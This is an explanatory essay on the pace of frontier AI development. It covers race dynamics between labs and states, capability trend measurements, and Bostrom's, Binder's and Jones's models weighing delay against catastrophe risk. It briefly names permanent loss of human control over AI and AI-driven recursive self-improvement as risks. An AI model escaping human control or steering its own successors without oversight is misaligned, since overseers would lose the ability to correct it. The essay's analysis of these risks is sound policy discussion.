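# Should the World Pursue Rapid AI Development, and Is the Race Driven by Fear of Missing Out?

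## The two questions and the speeds to choose from

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build these systems, and several expect to go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Their work raises two questions. The first is whether the world should want advanced AI soon, given that its development is already underway. The second is whether developers and governments hurry because they think speed is good or because they fear falling behind, which is popularly called fear of missing out.

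Four American companies lead the field. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some recent reports) makes Grok. They watch each other closely. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a score 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The United States and China are the two leading countries, and DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely.

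### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI often combine the claims that rapid development is good, that it is unavoidable, and that it is happening because everyone fears everyone else. The first is a value judgement, and the second is a prediction about whether people could stop it if they tried. The third is an explanation of behaviour, which could be true whether rapid development is good or terrible.

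Suppose a new painkiller spares patients great pain with few side effects, only one company knows how to make it, and a regulator could keep it off the market for years. Rapid development is then good, though the regulator could prevent it and the company has no rival to fear. Now suppose instead that the drug is addictive and does more harm than good, but is so easy to make that thousands of people cook it at home for their own use, regardless of what others are doing. Its spread is then unavoidable, but neither good nor the result of fear. Finally, suppose two companies can make the drug, and each would rather run another year of safety trials but skips them only because the other might sell first. If the untested drug harms patients, the haste is bad and fear explains all of it, but a regulator could end it immediately by ordering both companies to run the trials.

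Those two companies are in a race. Likewise, developers or states are in an AI race when each goes faster than it otherwise would because others may get ahead, so a company that would move just as quickly without rivals isn't racing.

Some arguments about the speed of AI development conclude more than their premises support. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He moves from fear of a rival to the claim that pausing is impossible, but his premise, if true, supports only the narrower claim that America could lose its lead if it paused and China did not. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the industry's "collective fatalism", the belief that if somebody can invent a technology, sooner or later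 somebody will. Even if that belief is true, it leaves open when the technology will be invented, which is the subject of a dispute about speed.

### Five speeds

The fastest option is for governments to help developers build larger data centres sooner than they could alone, by offering land, quick permits, cheap power or money. The Trump administration took this approach in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for quicker data centre permits and for federal land to build on.

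With no brake, a developer gets no special push and faces no limit aimed at its speed. It trains models and releases them when it judges them ready, subject to ordinary law and competitive pressure. A company may still choose to go slower than it could. Bessent advocates this approach, and he serves in the same administration, which shows how easily the two positions combine.

Pacing means continuing AI development at a deliberately limited speed. Its most prominent advocate is Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he does not want to halt training. Developers would keep building models but take enough time to align them (to make their aims and conduct match what people intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators with employee-like access would check that they had done so. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach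 critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes further proposals that Amodei and Altman both made on 30 November.

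A temporary pause goes further by stopping the advance of frontier capability, while safety work may continue. A developer could keep studying its existing models and, depending on the terms, keep selling them, but it could not train a stronger one until the pause ended. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that he speaks on these matters in a personal capacity.

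The slowest choice is a long ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for an international one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer can keep its teams together and plan the next model during a temporary pause, but under a long ban it would need a different business based on existing systems or on narrow tools that do not lead towards superintelligence.

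Each form of restraint can also be one developer's own choice or a common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer. A company can sincerely want pacing under a common rule but refuse to pace alone, so its current speed is weak evidence of the speed it would like the world to choose.

### How fast capability is moving

How much we lose or gain by delaying AI development for a year depends on how much AI advances in a year. No single number measures that progress. Four sets of figures from autumn 2026 come closest, but they disagree.

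METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most familiar one, the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fit a curve to each AI system's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A horizon of one week therefore means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert a week. How long the system itself runs is a separate matter.

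METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had described the original trend, from 2019 to 2025, as a doubling about every seven months. Task length grows a little over threefold in a year at the original rate and tenfold at the newer one. The two rates are not strictly comparable, though, because METR has changed its tasks over time.

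There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this measure. As of January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that calls for judgement rather than a checkable answer.

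The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into a single scale. A point on the scale has no everyday meaning, so the rate of change is more useful. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rate at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

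Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found a more dramatic speed-up. Scores on the company's own version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length their overall judgement that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and they thought AI assistance was the likely cause of most of the present speed-up. These findings bear on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

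This measures one company's pace, including models it has not released. Outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about a sixth above Epoch's 14. The comparisons use different models and starting dates, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who says that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed is generalising from Anthropic.

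OpenAI has also counted how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) complete research work at the company. The share completed rose from 23% in March to 46% in the newest count for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

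Agents succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take about 40 hours, but slightly less than half the time on OpenAI's own tasks that take two to four hours. The comparison is crude, but differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain a gap of ten times or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from similar data that benchmarks select for tidy tasks, and that forecasts built on them badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a point about current ability, but less of one about the trend, since OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks still doubled in well under a year.

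### Two readings of fear of missing out

Fear of falling behind is the desire to avoid the loss that comes from being slower than a rival. It is easy to confuse with desire for the prize, the extra money or power that goes to whoever arrives first, because both can make a company hurry. But if its rivals offered a truce, a company acting from fear would welcome it, while a company that wanted only the prize would still pursue the prize.

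On one reading, the fear is a sound response to a real loss, not confusion or panic. Martin thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Pressing on is then an equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. There is some evidence that the loss exists. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's redactions are further evidence, since the company described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

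On the other reading, the fear is a mistake or herd behavior. Each company takes the others' haste as a sign that haste pays off, while the others are hurrying for the same reason and know no more than it does. A fear can also be partly mistaken, when the loss is real but smaller than people imagine. In an example from ChinaTalk, American developers hold each new model back for an extra six months. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by learning from American models, they would also have to wait six months longer for each one. China's lag of six or seven months might then hardly change, rather than vanish as people might fear. By contrast, ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or research methods would make the United States lose a chunk of its lead, though probably not all of it.

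The two readings predict different behaviour. A developer whose fear is well founded should slow down once it has good evidence that its rivals have done so. A developer following the herd may not have looked closely at what its rivals are doing, so better information could change its course even if its rivals did not change theirs. Real companies probably act from both motives, and may judge one rival correctly while misjudging another.

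### The order of judgement

The value of speed has to be considered first, because it doesn't depend on the motives behind it. Faster AI could be good on balance even if fear drives it, or bad even if its developers are sincerely enthusiastic. The case for speed is that earlier AI would prevent deaths, suffering and lost income. Amodei, who argues for pacing, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The case against speed is the risk of catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

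The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Part of it is state hazard, the danger from having AI of a given capability, which adds up the longer the world stays at that level. Another part is step hazard, the danger from each advance to a stronger system, which more preparation might reduce. Slowing down can therefore add to the danger from state hazard while reducing step hazard. The answer also depends on whether we take the person-affecting view, which considers only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, or the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice.

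Motives come next, because they determine which remedy could work. If a developer hurries because it has good reason to fear its rivals, a rule that binds all of them can remove that fear. If the fear is mistaken, accurate information about the rivals may do more. Neither remedy will slow a developer that hurries because it believes speed is good, which would take a better argument or a law that binds it anyway. Motives need to be understood before it makes sense to ask what anyone can change, and whether "unavoidable" describes the technology or only the current arrangement among the people building it.

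## Counting what delay costs people alive today

The strongest argument for developing AI quickly is that people die while the world waits for it. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and illness. If advanced AI could cure much of what kills them, each year of delay would mean more people dying before the cures arrived.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented a form of murder. He saw little risk to weigh against those deaths because he dismissed the idea that AI might kill us.

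Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning that superintelligence might kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he accepts that it might but still finds a case for building it fairly soon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die of something else.

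In his working paper, he argues from the person-affecting view, so he counts only people alive now. In 2003 he argued from the impersonal view that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### The life-expectancy test

Bostrom first asks whether launching superintelligence today would give people more life, on average, than never launching it. If the same share of people, m, dies every year, the average person has 1/m years left, so a death rate of 1 in 40 means 40 more years. The death rate is m0 without superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it.

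Without superintelligence, the average person can expect q0/m0 years, adjusted for quality. If the world launches now, there is a chance x that everyone dies immediately and a chance 1 − x that everyone gets q1/m1. Launching is better when

(1 − x) · q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0)

In his main case, people have 40 years left without superintelligence. That is roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live about 1,400 years on average. If life became longer but no better, launching superintelligence today would raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was higher than 1 − 40/1,400, or about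 97%.

In his second case, ageing remains unsolved and superintelligence adds only 20 years, so people have 60 left instead of 40. The limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%. In the first case, doubling the quality of life raises the limit only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the added years already account for most of the gain.

The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. Someone who expects AI to bring little more than better cancer drugs should start from the 33% figure or a lower one.

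### Why "better than never" doesn't mean "better now"

The 97% comes from a test that compares launching today with never launching at all, so it is a mistake to take it as a reason to hurry, as people often do. Very few people who want to slow down propose never launching. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

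To compare now with later, he lets safety work reduce the danger over time. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let g be the share of that chance which safety work removes each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the chance after t years of waiting is p·e^(−rt). Meanwhile people go on dying at the rate m0. If the world launches after t years, the average person alive today can expect this many years of life:

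E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the life people get before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that follows. E(t) is highest if the world waits until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

and then launches. If the risk is already lower than that, waiting doesn't pay.

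Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. The average person could expect 40 more years of life if nobody ever launched, 700 if the launch came today, and about 910 if it came after 9.4 years.

The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a 1,400-year life as the reward, run as follows.

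| Share of the risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

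(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, which looks like a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.)

In the top row, where safety work achieves nothing, an immediate launch is recommended even at a 95% risk, because waiting wouldn't lower the risk and 95% is still under the 97% limit. The delay is also short when safety work is very fast, because the danger is soon gone. Long delays are recommended between these extremes, where the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

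An earlier model, in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), had a similar structure. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles, which is worrying if such actors make the decision.

### Discounting, caution and the worst off

All of this assumes that a year of life in the 29th century is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years at today's value, and 1,400 expected years are worth about 33. With those values, the limit in the life-expectancy test drops from 97% to 44%.

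The recommended delays also change, but mainly where safety work is slow. For a 50% risk that never falls, the recommendation changes from launching now to never launching. If the same risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years. If it halves each year, the best delay stays at 3.9 years, because the discount rate has little effect over such a short wait.

Discounting can also shorten the best delay. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, and life afterwards is twice as good. Raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% then shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. Without the improvement in quality, the same change lengthens it from 10.4 years to 12.5.

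Bostrom also allows for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, so he gives extra years less weight the more years a person already has. With a degree of caution typical of health economics studies, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, the delay in the same example grows from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even this fairly cautious version of the calculation favors going ahead while the risk that everyone dies is still 20.6%.

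Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people may not survive a long delay, and people with miserable lives have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

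Waiting looks better on the view that about 70 years is a full life and later years add little, because the young then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem unappealing mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence of how anyone would value their 900th year.

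### A two-year break-even

A simpler calculation counts actual deaths. At 170,000 a day, about 124 million people die in two years, or 1.5% of a world population of 8.3 billion. The calculation assumes that launching two years earlier would have saved all of them, which is generous to the case for speed.

Suppose that a launch today carries a 25% risk of killing everyone. On average, 75% of people survive it. If the launch comes two years later, 98.5% of people live to see it, and they then face a new risk, p. Waiting saves more lives if

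0.985 · (1 − p) > 0.75

which means that p must be below about 23.9%. Two years of waiting pay for themselves if they cut the risk by a little over one percentage point.

For a two-year delay to save lives on balance, a launch that carries a 5% risk today would need to carry a risk below about 3.6% after the wait. If the risk today is under 1.5%, the delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it made the launch perfectly safe, because more people would die waiting than an immediate launch would be expected to kill. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how low the risk already is and, separately, on whether waiting would lower it.

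This break-even favors waiting more than Bostrom's tables do because he assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people each year. About 62 million people actually die each year, which is 0.75%. The current rate is lower because most deaths are among the old, while most people alive are still some way from old age. His average is about right over a lifetime, but it overstates deaths over the next few years by a factor of more than three.

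The choice of death rate can change the answer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% of people die during that year who would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, a loss of about two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, which is why his table recommends waiting only eight months. At the real death rate, the loss is 0.6 points, so waiting a year is clearly worthwhile, and waiting several years probably is too. The gap between the two rates narrows over long delays, as people alive today grow older. But the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind is short enough for the real death rate to be the better guide.

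### What the numbers assume

Both calculations rest on assumptions that someone could reasonably reject.

- Cures arrive immediately and reach everyone. If an earlier launch would save only half of those 124 million people, waiting pays once it brings the 25% risk below about 24.4%. A lag between the launch and the cures makes less difference than it may seem, since launching two years later still pushes the cures back by two years.
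- Medicine makes no great advance in the meantime. Bostrom tries dropping this assumption. If people's death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, a pause of 1.3 years in one of his scenarios would grow to 6.3 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, and one reader complained that this leaves out the main rival to superintelligence as a way of saving lives. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.
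- The launch is a single event that either kills everyone or goes well. Bostrom says that the real process may be gradual, and that he uses one date to keep the structure clear.
- Only death counts as failure. If humans permanently lost control of AI but went on living, the formula would not register a catastrophe. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, and concludes that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. That inference needs life under such an AI to be worth living. Several readers thought that it could be far worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to dominate everyone else forever.
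- Somebody knows how large the risk is and how fast it is falling. Nobody does, and estimates of the starting risk vary so widely that they cover most of the columns in the table of delays.

Of these errors, the first and second may overstate the harm of delay, and the fourth may understate the harm of a failed launch. Most of the errors therefore bias the result towards speed, and they do not cancel out.

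### Where a pause should fall

Bostrom advises going quickly until superintelligence is ready and then pausing before its full release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system becomes available, because researchers, who until then can study only weaker systems, can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

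In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A 20% risk would fall to about 14% in less than four months and to 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years would only bring it to about 8%. The best pause is 1.3 years, because after that, waiting longer does more harm than good.

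He also considers a case in which the system is still five years away, the risk today is again 20%, and safety work in those five years would reduce the risk by only 5% a year. He concludes that the world should skip the five years if it could, and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. His argument therefore supports both rapid development and a pause. It depends on his guess that safety work goes much faster at the end, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on developers actually stopping once they have an extremely valuable product.

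In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, and developers run safety tests as the work goes on. Waiting until the tests look good then does better than any delay fixed in advance. The gain is under 4% in all eight of his scenarios, partly because he assumes infrequent, crude tests.

He also lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Work may move to less careful developers, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, there may be a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A short pause may also become a permanent ban. He gives no probabilities for any of these, so the list is a set of warnings for anyone designing a pause, but it can't show that pauses are bad on balance.

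The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer but is harder to end. If the United States and China were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

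### The critics and his replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects first to its moral basis, which gives no weight to future generations, even though Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives them enormous weight. Häggström accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer lets readers take away a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should rush to build superintelligence, and the modest one is that it should do so if the only people who mattered were those alive today.

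Many readers who commented on the paper online made the same complaint, some in harsher terms. He replied that the person-affecting view isn't his complete position, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view and it's useful to work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments already act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they serve all possible future people. That fairly describes much of politics, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a government can spend most of its budget on living people and still regard the end of humanity as far worse than the sum of their deaths.

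One reader tested how much it matters that Bostrom's formula counts only people alive today, by supposing that they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32%. With even this modest concern for the future, the launch can wait about 22 years, when the risk is about 16%, half as high.

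One reader objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that would die, so the reader imagined a treatment that gives 3% of people 1,400 years of life and kills the other 97%. Under the life-expectancy test, this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies, and almost everybody would find it monstrous. Worse, anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer this treatment to a 97% chance of extinction, since it is sure to leave some people alive.

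Bostrom replied that the test shows only that, on its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He added that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a technology to develop, even when the expected numbers match, and that the treatment would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His first point is convincing, and anyone who quotes the 97% as his advice is misquoting him. But the distinctions he added concede something to the critics, because they mean life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

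Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper mostly measures how long and how well people live and neglects what they want. He says an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Other readers objected that most parents want their children to have long and happy lives, and would not gamble those lives for extra centuries of their own. In the paper, Bostrom says that an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might accept an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent. He thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

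They may well cancel out among relatives who are already alive. But people also want their children to have children and humanity to continue after them, and no opposing wish offsets that. When readers raised the wish for the world not to end, he answered that it needed a separate analysis, which his paper leaves for later. Until that analysis exists, a person who shares the wish should treat his recommended delays as too short, unless waiting would expose humanity to other dangers that superintelligence could have removed.

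## Weighing economic growth and future generations

The person-affecting calculations leave out everyone not yet born, and there could be an enormous number of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling the universe later rather than sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. If each lived about a century, every century of delay would lose 10^23 potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

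His bolder estimate includes human minds that run on computers. He estimates that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain requires 10^17 or fewer. The loss is then about 10^29 lives per second.

Someone who stopped there would conclude that almost nothing matters more than speed. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay loses only a little of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally good. One more percentage point of probability that humanity gets that future is worth 1% of a billion years, which is 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he says that cutting the risk by a single point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (Many later writers, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, use his title phrase for what extinction would cost,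 although he meant the cost of delay.)

He added that someone who counts only people alive today should care much more about speed, a case Bostrom (2026) later worked out in detail.

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years also assumes that the distant future matters as much as next year. He says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting, but even a little greatly shortens the delay that a better chance of survival would justify. At a discount rate of 1% a year, raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 15 months.

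### Doubts about counting possible people

Critics question both adding up well-being across people and the appeal to a long future. On the person-affecting view, someone who never exists has lost nothing, so the delay does not harm the people it prevents from existing. Adding up well-being implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

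If we refuse to count future people, it is hard to explain why a policy that made life miserable in 200 years would be wrong, as most of us think it would be. Bostrom notes that almost anything we do on a large scale changes which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who is born. The policy would therefore make almost nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, because without it the people living then wouldn't exist.

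Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object to the argument from future generations on political grounds. It implies that we should reduce the risk of catastrophe even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and they think a democratic government can't base its policy on that. They also think governments don't need the argument, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

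The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the future is as long as Bostrom's argument requires. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, by Harris, reports Thorstad's finding that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. For example, if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century and survives this one, it will last about five centuries on average, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 1% of that, or five years. If the risk were 1% a century, the same cut would add 100 years.

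Neither figure is anywhere near Bostrom's 10 million. For the number to be that large, the danger has to fall almost to zero after the present period. A well-aligned superintelligence might make that happen, but this is a further claim that anyone using his number needs to defend.

### Waiting while other dangers remain

Humanity could also be destroyed by something else while it waits, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Binder's 2021 model of deployment risk weighs those dangers against the danger of launching too soon. Let h be the yearly hazard of extinction from everything else, and let p(t) be the chance that a launch after t years would go well. The chance that humanity survives until the launch and then through it is

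W(t) = e^(−h·t) · p(t)

Waiting raises W for as long as p grows, in proportion to its current size, by more than h each year. The best moment to launch is when the two rates are equal. If the launch risk falls at a steady rate r, that happens when the risk is down to

h/(h + r)

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk shrinks by a tenth each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%, which takes about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. Waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 95%, even after allowing for the background hazard during those years.

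With the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay in Bostrom's person-affecting calculation was 9.4 years. His formula is nearly identical to Binder's, but the two count different losses from waiting. Bostrom's person-affecting version uses the 2.5% of people he assumes die each year, while Binder's uses a 0.1% chance that humanity ends. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about which of those numbers to use.

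The hazard rate is a guess. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% a year shortens the best delay from 38 years to about 17 and raises the tolerable launch risk to almost 9%. A selfish actor, such as a government under threat, might use a rate that high. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could then backfire by making the launch safe enough to tempt such a government but still too risky for everyone else. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction and assumes that a successful launch ends all the other dangers.

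### How much risk is income worth?

Binder's rule covers only survival, but most arguments for rapid AI development also include the claim that it will make people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk those gains would justify. He imagines a planner who wants the highest expected welfare for everyone. In his example, consumption per person grows by 10% a year while AI runs, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Running AI also carries a 1% or 2% risk of extinction each year. Jones says he made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off.

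The planner chooses how many years, T, to run AI before shutting it down for good. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If today's consumption is 1 and humanity survives, everyone then consumes c = e^(gT) forever, where g is the growth rate. With a yearly risk of δ, the chance of survival is e^(−δT), so the planner maximises

e^(−δT) · u(c)

where u(c) is how good a year of life is at consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. The best plan is to run AI until

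v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000.

At a 1% risk of losing something worth six years' consumption, another year of AI carries an expected loss of 0.06 of a year's consumption and a gain of 0.10, so the planner should start. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 0.12 while the gain stays at 0.10, so the planner should never turn AI on.

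At a 1% risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. Jones uses γ to measure how quickly extra income loses value. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling that even infinite income can't raise it above.

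The case of γ = 2 is easy to work by hand. To match the value of 6 today, u(c) has to be 7 − 1/c. An extra unit of consumption then adds 1/c² to wellbeing, so

v(c) = (7 − 1/c) / (c · 1/c²) = 7c − 1

Setting 7c − 1 equal to 10 gives c = 11/7, or about 1.57. The planner should run AI until people are 57% richer. At 10% growth, that takes ln(1.57)/0.10, or about 4.5 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.045), or about 4%.

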